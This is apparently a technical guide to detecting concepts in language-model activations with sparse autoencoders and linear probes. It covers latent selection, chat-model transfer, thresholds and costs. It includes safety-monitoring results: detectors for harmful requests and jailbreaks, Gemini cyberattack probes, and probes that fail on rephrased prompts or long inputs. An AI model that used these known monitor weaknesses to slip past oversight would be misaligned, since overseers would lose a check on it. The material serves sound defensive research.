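Loading a published SAE takes a few lines of code. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues tell users to install the Python library SAELens and give the names of the release and the SAE. The team then runs its text through the language model, records the activations at the SAE's layer and passes them through the SAE's encoder. McDougall and colleagues recommend dictionaries with about 64,000 or 256,000 latents, of which 30 to 60 are active per token, at one of four layers between 25% and 85% of the model's depth. The team can browse the latents on the website Neuronpedia before loading an SAE.

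The table lists general suites of sparse autoencoders for open models. Base models are trained only to continue text, while chat versions are trained further to follow instructions.

| Suite | Models | Layers and sites | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1 8B | All layers; residual stream, attention and MLP | Base |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | All layers; residual stream, attention and MLP | Base and chat |
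| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B | All layers; residual stream only | Base, except Qwen3.5 27B (chat) |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features* | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | All layers and three sites, but only some residual-stream layers for 8B | Chat |

Published SAEs have patchy coverage, especially of chat models. *Qwen-Scope* has SAEs for the chat version of only one of its seven models, and it leaves out some sizes. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trained its own SAEs for Qwen3 0.6B and 4B, but could use Goodfire's for the chat versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.3 70B. Suites also lag behind the models. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3, but Gemma 4 is already out, and the suite for the newer Qwen3.8-27B covers little besides code.

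Most of the published dictionaries are fairly narrow. Those in Qwen-Scope have 32,000 to 128,000 latents, so by Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule they probably lack latents for concepts that occur less than once in 128,000 tokens. Some latents are also unusable. He, Shu and colleagues inspected a sample from Llama Scope by hand and could recognise no pattern in about 10% of them.

### Finding and checking the latent

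To find the latents for a medical concept, it is better to compare texts that contain the concept with similar texts that don't. Looking for the most active latents on a few medical questions doesn't work well. According to *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), many highly active latents reflect punctuation, formatting or broad patterns of discourse, and related ideas are often spread over several latents.

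*Qwen-Scope* does this for toxic language. It scores each latent by

Δ = (share of toxic texts on which it fires) − (share of clean texts on which it fires)

and counts a latent as firing on a text if it is active on any token. Suppose one latent fires on 90% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones, and another on 95% and 60%. The second catches more toxic texts, but its Δ is only 0.35, against 0.85 for the first, and it probably responds to something more general. The detector keeps the few latents with the highest Δ and flags a text if any of them fires. Nothing is left to train.

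In the best layers of two Qwen3 models, this gave an F1 score above 0.90 on English text. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the detector flags). The Qwen researchers selected the latents using 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts, but a tenth of that data gave about 99% of the performance. The layer with the highest single Δ was usually the best or close to it, so a team can choose the layer without a separate test. Latents selected on English text also worked well on Russian and French, less well on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic.

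Half of the test texts were toxic, which makes the score look better than it would in use. If precision and recall are both 90% on such a set, the detector flags 10% of clean texts, so false alarms would far outnumber real cases wherever toxic messages are rare. The false alarm rate also rises with text length. A latent that fires by mistake on one token in 10,000 flags about 1% of 100-token messages but almost 10% of 1,000-token documents. The team would do better with a threshold above zero, chosen using examples as long as its real inputs.

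A few prompts are enough to find candidate latents but too few to choose between them. If a latent fires at random on half of all texts, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on all of five positive prompts and none of five negative ones. In a dictionary with 10,000 such latents, about ten would pass this test by luck. With 20 prompts of each kind, almost certainly none would.

The meaning of the latent depends on the negative examples. If the team compares requests for medical advice with recipes, it may find a latent for medicine in general or for questions in general. The negatives should therefore include medical text that contains no request, such as a drug leaflet, and requests for other kinds of advice.

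Researchers often check a candidate latent by steering, which means changing its value while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. He, Xiong and colleagues looked for latents behind step-by-step reasoning. They gave models 1,000 mathematics questions, asking each once for a direct answer and once for reasoning first, and kept the latents whose average values at the first generated token differed most between the two versions. They then raised the value of each candidate separately at that token and selected those that reliably helped. In the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B, steering raised accuracy on directly asked mathematics questions from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when asked to reason. Steering made no difference on a set of hard science questions, where asking for reasoning didn't help either.

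Steering tests whether a latent affects the model's behaviour, but a detector needs a latent that fires when the concept is present and not otherwise. For the medical detector, testing on labelled examples not used to choose the latent is therefore a more important check than steering. Conversely, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a latent's usefulness in a classifier does not establish what the original model computes.

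When no single latent is good enough, *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds a small set. It first trains an ordinary classifier on the model's activations, then adds SAE latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best accounts for the remaining difference between the classifier's outputs and what the latents already chosen can predict. On six image and two text datasets, the resulting sets stayed close to the classifier's accuracy with far fewer concepts than comparable methods. A team that only needs a detector could use the classifier alone, since the latents mainly help people see what the decision depends on.

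### From the base model to the chat version

The team's model is a chat model because it answers users, but Llama Scope's SAEs were trained on the base model. To test whether such SAEs still work on a chat model, He, Shu and colleagues ran about 4,000 chat histories through the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B, replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction one layer at a time. They measured the added loss, which is how much worse the model then predicts the next token. They tested two SAE widths at each of the 32 layers and saw no significant deterioration except at the last layer.

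At layer 15, the wider SAE added 0.162 to the base model's loss but only 0.090 to the chat model's. He, Shu and colleagues suggest that the chat tasks are less sensitive to reconstruction errors, so the smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE fits the chat model better.

Results on other models are similar. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a Gemma Scope SAE added 0.863 to the loss of the base Gemma 2 2B and 0.886 to that of the chat version, although both tests used web text, not conversations. Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. Both kinds behaved almost identically when inserted into the tuned model at five of the six layers tested, and the exception was again the deepest. OpenAI relied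 on this kind of transfer in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o and using it on conversations with later versions.

These tests are less useful for a detector, which reads a single latent, because they measure the whole reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues found that on Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained on the base model added almost as little loss as SAEs trained on the chat model, but scored worse on explained variance. They speculate that chat training mostly changes the strength of existing features and adds a few new ones that have little effect on the next token. A concept that exists only in chat, such as a particular kind of request, could be one of those new features. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, further training on chat data improved the reconstruction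 of the refusal direction but hardly changed the loss, which fits this explanation.

The team can avoid much of this uncertainty by running its contrasting prompts through the chat model. If a latent from a base-model SAE separates new examples in the chat model, it works as a detector, even if the rest of the dictionary transfers poorly.

An SAE can be useless on a different model or layer without causing an error message. Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both have activations with 4,096 entries, so an SAE trained on one will run on activations from the other. But the two models learned their directions separately, so the latents' descriptions would no longer apply. The SAE also has to be used on the layer it was trained on.

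Using a sparse autoencoder on texts longer than its training documents does less harm. He, Shu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on documents of up to 1,024 tokens, then tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens of each document, the reconstruction error was on average 12% higher than on the training data, and an average of 55 latents were active per token instead of 50.

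Special tokens are a bigger risk. Llama Scope's training excluded activations at the beginning-of-text and end-of-text markers, and Qwen-Scope's excluded unusually large activations, which mostly occur at the first token. An SAE's output at these positions may be meaningless, but the rule in *Qwen-Scope* flags a text if a latent fires anywhere. A team using this rule should skip those positions. The training data for base SAEs may also have contained few of the markers that separate turns in a conversation, so the contrasting prompts should use the chat format.

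### Adapting the SAE or the model

If the published SAE has no good latent, the team can continue training it on its own text, but the SAE may then become worse at reconstructing other text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on general web text and then fine-tuned it on 1 billion tokens of United Nations debates. Explained variance on the debates rose from 0.695 to 0.850. On general text, it fell from 0.719 to 0.515, and the number of active latents per token rose from 50 to 81.

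In a 2024 comparison on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, fine-tuning a general SAE on 1 to 10 million tokens of textbooks on one subject improved its reconstruction of activations on that subject but hardly changed its encoder. The latents kept firing on the same passages and had the same interpretations, so this would not help a team looking for a missing latent, even with a better reconstruction score. Google DeepMind has also compared chat-tuned SAEs with probes as detectors.

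Another option is to leave the SAE alone and adapt the language model to it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with low-rank updates, which replace a weight matrix W by

W + BA

where B and A are much smaller matrices and only they are trained. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an update of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. With 15 million tokens of training, the method closed 30 to 55% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model running on the SAE's reconstruction. On the team's 8-billion-parameter model, that much training would take at most half an hour on an H100, or about a dollar.

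Adapting the model to an existing sparse autoencoder is useful when the model needs to run on the autoencoder's reconstruction, for instance to trace how latents affect its answers. It doesn't help with a missing concept, because the dictionary stays the same. It also changes the model, so findings about the adapted version may not hold for the one the team uses.

### Training on a single subject

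The 2024 comparison tested two other methods besides fine-tuning. One trained a small SAE directly on the textbooks. The other trained a small SAE on the residual, which is what the general SAE fails to reconstruct:

e = x − x̂

In the residual method, the general SAE should already capture common patterns, such as verbs and punctuation, so the small one can use its latents for the subject matter. Both small SAEs had two latents per activation dimension, compared with 16 for the general one.

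Fine-tuning and direct training recovered slightly more of the loss caused by the general SAE's errors, while the residual SAE found latents that were rarer in ordinary web text and less similar to existing ones. For college mathematics, two raters scored 100 random latents from each small SAE, without knowing which SAE each came from, on a scale from 0 (unrelated to mathematics) to 2 (strongly associated with it). The residual latents scored higher on average, and the result for biology was similar. The test covered only one model and a few subjects, and the raters were a researcher who ran the comparison and a colleague. Still, for a team that wants a detector, the residual SAE's latents are more relevant than the small difference in recovered loss, because average loss depends so little on rare concepts.

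Most of the computing went into running the base model. The same would be true of the team's 8-billion-parameter model, where training an SAE with 8,192 latents on 10 million tokens would take 8.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for the base model and only 0.4 × 10¹⁶ for the SAE. The whole run would take about three and a half minutes on an H100 and cost 12 cents. The saved activations take up only 82 GB, so the team could reuse them to try many SAE settings for almost no extra money.

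Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues developed the residual method further under the name SAE Boost. Their residual SAEs have 1,024 latents, with an average of five active per token. The residual SAE takes the original activation as input and predicts the general SAE's error, and the two outputs are added. The table gives the explained variance on three kinds of text, with and without the residual SAE. The Llama results use a published SAE from Llama Scope.

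| Text | Llama-3.1 8B, general SAE | With residual SAE | Qwen-2.5-7B, general SAE | With residual SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.551 | 0.702 | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.657 | 0.713 | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| UN debates | 0.668 | 0.756 | 0.693 | 0.774 |

On general text, the scores changed by less than 1%. A team can also attach several residual SAEs at once. With all three attached to the Qwen SAE, explained variance was 0.770 on the debates and 0.715 on general text, almost the same as with one. A simpler method, which adds 1,024 randomly initialized latents to the general SAE and trains only those, did nearly as well as SAE Boost. It also reached 0.774 on the debates, and it scored 0.716 on general text, against 0.719 for SAE Boost. Both methods freeze the old latents, and the main benefit seems to come from that.

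Training a residual SAE of this size isn't necessarily cheap. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues used 1 billion tokens per subject at layer 24. On Llama-3.1 8B, this takes about nine hours on an H100 and costs $18, almost as much as the team's general SAE with 131,072 latents, because the base model has to process the same amount of text. But that is a million tokens per latent, compared with about 2,400 for the GPT-4 SAE, so a much smaller corpus might be enough.

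A team can also train an SAE on text from a single domain instead of using a general one. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), a study from the company Parsed, describes SAEs trained on about 50 million tokens of medical text, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They consistently explained about 15 to 20% more variance than comparable Gemma Scope SAEs. The study's examples of their latents include ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and femur fractures, while its examples from Gemma Scope on the same kind of text include ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". By the usual formulas, training one such SAE with 65,536 latents on the 9-billion-parameter model would take less than half an hour on an H100.

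This published SAE is the closest to what the team needs, but its corpus is less suitable than it sounds. About 94% of the examples come from a single set of medical entrance exam questions, and the researchers put all the examples into a uniform format, so some of the improvement may come from learning what exam questions look like. Someone who describes a rash and asks what to do writes quite differently, so the team would need to add real conversations.

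A narrow corpus also limits the useful width of an SAE. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about a million latents on the 9-billion-parameter model, which leaves only 47 training tokens per latent, and they propose using 2 billion tokens in future. *Beyond Top Words* (2026), which trains SAEs on single document collections to find topics, reports that a wider dictionary helps only if the corpus has enough material to support it. Allowing more latents to be active per document generally gave more usable latents, but a smaller share passed validation. The paper suggests a larger dictionary with eight active latents per document for scientific abstracts with many stable subfields, and fewer active latents for newsgroup posts and news reports.

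### Small SAEs as safety detectors

A narrow SAE can also describe what is normal, so that anything unusual stands out. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on only about 206,000 activations per model, each from the last token of a safe response. That is about 13 activations per latent, far too few to expect a well-defined concept behind each one. But the method doesn't need to name latents. It groups the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters by their latent values and keeps a set M of the 25 to 400 latents that fire most often. The score of a new response is its distance from the nearest cluster's average μ, measured on those latents alone:

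score = sum over j in M of |zⱼ − μⱼ|

A high score means that the response is unlike the safe examples, which the detector takes as a sign of danger.

On five models with 8 billion parameters or more, the unsupervised SAE detector had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 for harmful requests, hateful language and attacks designed to bypass safety training. A supervised linear classifier on the latents scored 0.97 to 0.99. The difference is larger at a practical threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate on Llama 3 8B, the unsupervised detector caught 46% of unsafe responses and the supervised one caught 91%. The SAE itself contributed little to the average result, since a standard Gaussian mixture model fitted directly to the activations had a mean AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.904 for the SAE method.

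Unfamiliar but harmless text caused many more false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help, neither of which was in the training data. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text, the detector flagged 12% to 92% of this new text, depending on the model. Adjusting the scores separately for each cluster reduced this to at most 4%. The adjustment used about 3,100 unsafe responses and 540 new harmless ones, 1% of each set. Even about ten labelled examples of each kind raised AUROC on the mixed test set from 0.27–0.75 to 0.73–0.89. Such a detector may catch a kind of harm that nobody has labelled, but it needs some labels to tell harmful text from text that is merely new.

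### What a narrow SAE misses

An SAE can't learn a latent for something that never occurs in its training text. If the team trains only on medical conversations, it may find separate latents for dosage, symptoms and diagnosis, but not one for an unrelated concept that affects the model's answers, such as whether the user seems to be testing it. The team would have no sign that this latent was missing, because explained variance on medical text could still be high. This defeats much of the purpose of training an SAE, which is to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A residual SAE is less limited because it is used alongside the general dictionary.

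A narrow corpus also hides false alarms. If every question in the corpus is medical, a latent for questions and a latent for medical questions fire on exactly the same texts. Anyone who read the passages that most activate the general question latent would see only medical text and would probably label it "medical questions", a mistake that would show up only on other text.

Some latents pass this test. In the 2024 comparison, a mathematics latent for associativity did not fire on the web text the researchers searched, and one for factorized expressions rarely fired on it. A latent from the biology textbooks responded to energy loss and the second law of thermodynamics. These were among the examples the raters liked best, so they don't indicate how specific a typical latent is.

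To check a latent on ordinary text, the team can run 10 million tokens of web text through half of the 8-billion-parameter model, which takes about three and a half minutes. If the latent never fires, the team can be 95% confident that it fires less than about once in 3.3 million tokens of similar text. This assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't quite true, because a topic that sets off the latent once will often do so many times in the same document. The team should also include near misses that are rare on the web, such as veterinary questions and conversations between doctors.

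## Training a supervised probe for a single concept

If no available SAE has a good latent for requests for medical advice, the team can train a linear probe on labelled examples instead. The computing costs less than a cent. Nearly all the work goes into preparing the examples, because a probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

### Defining the concept and collecting examples

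The team first has to decide what counts as an example of the concept. A parent who asks whether to take a feverish child to hospital is clearly requesting medical advice. People often disagree about less clear cases, such as a student's question about how insulin works or a question about a dog's medicine. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, they agreed on 78% of them, and on only 58% in a dataset that often required cultural background knowledge. Each researcher agreed somewhat more often with the labels of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, at 87% overall. The team should therefore write down a rule and have two people try it on a small sample before labelling thousands of examples.

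The negative examples need as much care as the positive ones. The most useful are near misses, which share the subject or form of a positive example but not the concept. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The near misses for these probes include a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. For the medical probe, the team can use the same kinds of near miss as for choosing a latent, such as drug leaflets and requests for cooking advice.

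A language model can write many of the examples. McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages directly, but the results relied too much on particular words. They then had it write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, involving the same kinds of people and the same subject. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote two messages that were as similar as possible, in a given language, tone, length and style. They discarded messages that had a middling stakes score, had a low confidence rating, or were dominated by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial". This produced about 8,000 examples. A classifier that only counted words could still label 88.9% of the training data correctly, so such clues are hard to remove entirely.

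### Choosing the layer

Probes usually work best on layers near the middle of the model. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that tokens belonging to a concept become easier to tell from other tokens as depth increases, until the improvement levels off in the middle layers. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation. They divided the training data into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four.

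A later layer may work better for some concepts. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) read activations at 95% of the model's depth to detect names, dates and citations that the model had made up. The team can record activations from all 32 layers of its model in one pass and compare the layers, as long as it doesn't use the final test examples to choose one.

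### Choosing which tokens to read

A text has one activation per token, but the team needs one score per text. Let sⱼ = w·xⱼ be the probe's score for token j in a text of T tokens. The simplest options are the score of the last token, the mean of all scores and the maximum. An attention probe instead learns a second direction, q, which decides how much each token counts:

score = sum over j of αⱼ × (w·xⱼ), where αⱼ = e^(q·xⱼ) / (e^(q·x₁) + … + e^(q·x_T))

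The weights αⱼ add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average.

Suppose a message has 200 tokens and the threshold is 0. The 20 tokens in a request for advice score 3 each, and the other 180 score −1. The mean is −0.6, so a mean-pooled probe misses the request, while a max-pooled probe scores 3 and detects it. An attention probe also detects it if q·x is 3 higher for the request tokens than for the rest. Each request token then has about 20 times the weight of a token outside the request, so together the 20 tokens get 69% of the weight and the score is about 1.8.

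If the same 20 tokens are part of a 20,000-token document, they get only 2% of the attention weight, and the score falls to −0.9. The maximum is still 3, but using it produces more false alarms on longer texts, as does using a latent that can fire on any token.

Kramár and colleagues saw both problems in probes trained only on short prompts. They tested these probes on long prompts, most of which were computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to do the same job.

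| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention within short windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

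The fourth detector takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so the rest of a long document can't dilute a short request, and a single odd token is less likely to trigger the detector. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

The best way to turn token activations into one prediction for a text depends on how the concept appears in it. For high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues got the best results from attention, the mean and a similar weighted average, and poor results from the last token. Their explanation is that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Goldberg and colleagues studied concepts that occupy only part of a text, such as an emotion in one sentence. On three text datasets, the last token gave F1 scores of 0.21 to 0.45, the mean gave 0.28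 to 0.52, and using only the most strongly activated tokens gave 0.45 to 0.70. A request for medical advice could be a whole message or one line in a long one, so the team should test several methods on texts as long as its real inputs.

A team can also make the last token more informative by adding a question after the text. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, an OpenAI study, Tillman and Mossing (2025) added questions such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and probed the activations that followed. This improved the probes considerably, especially when labels were scarce, but the model has to process the text a second time with the question added.

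### Fitting the probe

The two standard methods are the difference of class means and logistic regression. Logistic regression needs a strong penalty on large weights. If the team trains on 1,600 of its 2,000 examples, the probe has 4,096 weights for 1,600 labels. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so accuracy on the training data doesn't show whether the probe has learned the concept.

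The popular Python library scikit-learn minimises

sum of the logistic losses + ‖w‖² / (2C)

so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Tillman and Mossing got the best results on raw activations at C = 0.001, which makes the penalty a thousand times as strong as the library's default. The team can try several values by cross-validation in a few minutes.

Poor training settings can make a simple probe look worse than it is. On a set of public classification tasks, a linear probe trained by Kramár and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regressions from earlier work reached about 0.95. They attribute the gap to settings they had tuned for much larger probes.

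### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on how rare the concept is in real use. If a share p of messages is positive, and the probe catches a share r of them and flags a share f of the negatives, then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 messages.

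| Share of positives | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 21,500 | 500 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 430 | 990 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43 | 999 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

The same probe's alarms are nearly always right in the first row and nearly always wrong in the last. Most published test sets resemble the first row, because researchers balance them. For half of the alarms to be right when 1 message in 1,000 is positive, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04%, assuming the probe still caught 43% of the positives at that threshold. It would probably catch fewer, so the rate would have to be even lower.

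Measuring a false-alarm rate as low as 0.04% takes many negatives. That rate means four false alarms in 10,000 negative messages, so a test set with 1,000 negatives would probably produce none. Wrong labels also limit how low a rate the test can measure. If 1% of the supposed negatives are really positive, even a perfect detector will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1%.

When people review the alarms, the team can choose the threshold without labels. If the reviewers can read 100 of 100,000 messages a day, the threshold is the score that only 0.1% of recent messages exceed. The team still needs labels to find out how many real cases the reviewers will see.

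Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by giving each kind of error a weight: 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless prompt that resembles an attack. In an earlier version, a missed attack had a weight of 1. With the earlier weights, the short-window probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts and missed 17% of short attacks. With the later weights, it flagged 0.7% and missed 9%. Which is better depends on what happens after an alarm, because blocking a harmless user is worse than sending the message to a second check.

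### Testing on text from another source

A probe's final test should use text from a different source than its training data. McKenzie and colleagues' probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on new examples from GPT-4o, but averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets, including medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, and social media posts. The same method on Llama-3.1 8B reached 0.887.

A few real examples can recover part of the lost performance. When the researchers trained the finished probe further on examples similar to the test data, as few as 32 improved it. Synthetic data still helped even when they had 256 such examples. The team could therefore start with synthetic text and add real messages once it has some.

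### When a probe learns the wrong thing

Suppose the team takes its positive examples from a forum where people ask doctors for advice and its negative examples from a cookbook. Suppose also that the model represents the medical topic and the act of asking for advice along perpendicular directions, and that the topic signal is twice as strong as the advice signal. The table shows how two possible probes score four kinds of text.

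| Text | Topic | Request | Score with w = (2, 1) | Score with w = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical request | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Drug leaflet | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Request for cooking advice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference of means between medical requests and recipes is (2, 1), and the halfway threshold is 2.5. The probe classifies every new forum post and every new recipe correctly. It also flags every drug leaflet, because the medical topic alone contributes four of the five points that a request scores, which is enough to pass the threshold. If 1% of real messages request medical advice and another 5% only mention medicine, the probe flags all 6%, and its precision is 17%.

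The team can detect this problem with a control set of near misses, but not with a test set from the same two sources. The team should measure the false-alarm rate separately for leaflets, cooking requests and recipes, since an average over all negatives could hide the problem.

Adding the near misses to the training data helps only if the method can use them. With equal numbers of leaflets, cooking requests and recipes as negatives, the difference of means still points along (2, 1). The halfway threshold rises only to 3.3, so the probe still flags the leaflets. Logistic regression can shift the probe's direction towards (1, 2), where a threshold of 3 separates medical requests from everything else. A threshold of 4.5 on the original direction would also work, but the gap between medical requests and the nearest negatives would be half as wide, leaving less room for noise.

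*False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for detecting malicious requests relied on how instructions are phrased and on trigger words. One probe scored 100% on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, but 27.5% on a cleaned version that controls for these patterns. On three other collections, its score fell from at least 99% to between 18% and 37%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the probe was following these patterns even when they led to the wrong answer.

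McKenzie and colleagues found milder cases by writing difficult prompts by hand. Their probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". It also failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". Near misses remained difficult for the Gemini probes too. The short-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security.

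One check that takes little compute is to train a word-count classifier on the same data. If it does as well as the probe on text from another source, vocabulary alone is enough for the task, and the probe may have learned nothing more. When McKenzie and colleagues ran this check, their probe did far better than the word-count classifier on the outside datasets.

### What a probe costs

Suppose the team has 2,000 passages of 200 tokens each. Running them through half of the 8-billion-parameter model takes

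2,000 × 200 × 8.0 × 10⁹ = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs

or about 8 seconds on the H100 at 40% utilization, which costs half a cent. The $20 SAE with 131,072 latents took about 4,500 times as much. Recording all 32 layers doubles the time to 16 seconds, and with one averaged activation per passage and layer, the data takes up about 0.5 GB. Fitting a linear probe adds almost nothing.

The labels cost far more. If a person takes a minute per passage and earns $30 an hour, each label costs 50 cents and a dataset of 2,000 passages costs $1,000. If the labels require a doctor who takes two minutes per passage and charges $100 an hour, the dataset costs about $6,700. If a language model generates synthetic examples instead, reading and writing a total of 1,000 tokens per finished passage, including the label and discarded drafts, at $10 per million tokens, each example costs a cent and all 2,000 cost $20.

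These rates are assumptions, but McKenzie and colleagues' spending gives a rough upper limit on the cost of synthetic data. They spent about $7,000 on computing for the whole project, including dataset generation, relabelling and failed experiments. Even if all of it had gone into the 8,000 training examples, each would have cost about 88 cents.

Synthetic labels cost more when they require research. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, find the names, dates and other specific details in long answers and check each one by searching the web. They describe this as expensive. The labels also contained many errors. When the researchers inserted known mistakes into text based on Wikipedia, the process found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels.

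A team can reuse labels for another model because the labels describe the text. The team only has to run the text through the new model and fit the probe again. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small on answers that Llama-3.1 8B had written, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers.

### When an SAE becomes cheaper

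The team's $20 SAE provides about 65 latents for every cent, whereas each probe needs its own labels. Training a probe for each of the about 12 million working latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest Claude dictionary would cost $240 million, even with synthetic labels at $20 per concept. But no team needs 12 million detectors, so the costs should be compared only for the concepts a team wants to detect.

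Let S be the cost of the SAE, P the cost of labels for training a probe, and L the cost of the labels needed to pick out a latent. Suppose the SAE has a usable latent for a share h of the concepts. When it does, the team spends L instead of P. When it doesn't, the team adds more labels to those it already has and trains a probe, so it spends P in total. The SAE therefore saves h × (P − L) per concept on average, and pays for itself after

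K = S / (h × (P − L)) concepts

Both methods also need a labelled test set, which cancels out.

The Qwen researchers' toxicity detector worked nearly as well with 400 examples as with 4,000, so 400 labels are a reasonable estimate for choosing an SAE latent, compared with the 2,000 allotted to a probe. If half of the concepts have a usable latent, the SAE saves an average of 800 labels per concept, which is $400 at 50 cents per human label but only $8 at one cent per synthetic label.

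| SAE | Cost | Break-even, human labels | Break-even, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | $0 | 1 concept | 1 concept |
| 131,072 latents, 1 billion tokens | $20 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 million latents, 16 billion tokens | $1,340 | 4 | 168 |
| 524,288 latents, 136 billion tokens | $6,400 | 16 | 800 |
| The whole Gemma Scope suite | $90,000 | 225 | 11,250 |

The fourth row shows what it would cost to train an SAE on the team's model with the width and number of pretraining tokens that Tillman and Mossing used for GPT-4o. With human labels, a wide SAE recovers its cost after a handful of concepts. With synthetic labels, the break-even point is 50 times higher, which is more concepts than most small teams would ever monitor. If only a tenth of the concepts have a usable latent, all the figures for SAEs that the team has to train rise another fivefold, before rounding. Such a low share is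 most likely for rare concepts and narrow dictionaries.

The result depends most on the difference between P and L. If 400 labels are also enough to train a good probe, the difference is zero and the SAE never recovers its training cost through detection. The calculation also holds only if the latent detects the concept as well as the probe, which the team would have to test. However, it leaves out the SAE's value for finding concepts that nobody has thought of.

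### Running probes in practice

Once trained, a probe takes almost no extra compute to run, because the model already computes the activations when it answers. A linear probe on the team's model takes 8,192 FLOPs per token, while a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters takes 16 billion, about 2 million times as many. For a million 1,000-token messages a day, the monitor needs about 11 H100-hours, or $22, and the probe needs 0.02 seconds on the same GPU. If someone else runs the model, the probe loses this advantage because the team has to compute the activations itself.

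Language models can still be more accurate than probes. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, the best language model caught 55% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the probe caught 43%. A team can combine the two by scoring every message with the probe and passing only the uncertain ones to the language model. In the same study, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B performed as well when it checked only 40% of the messages as when it checked all of them.

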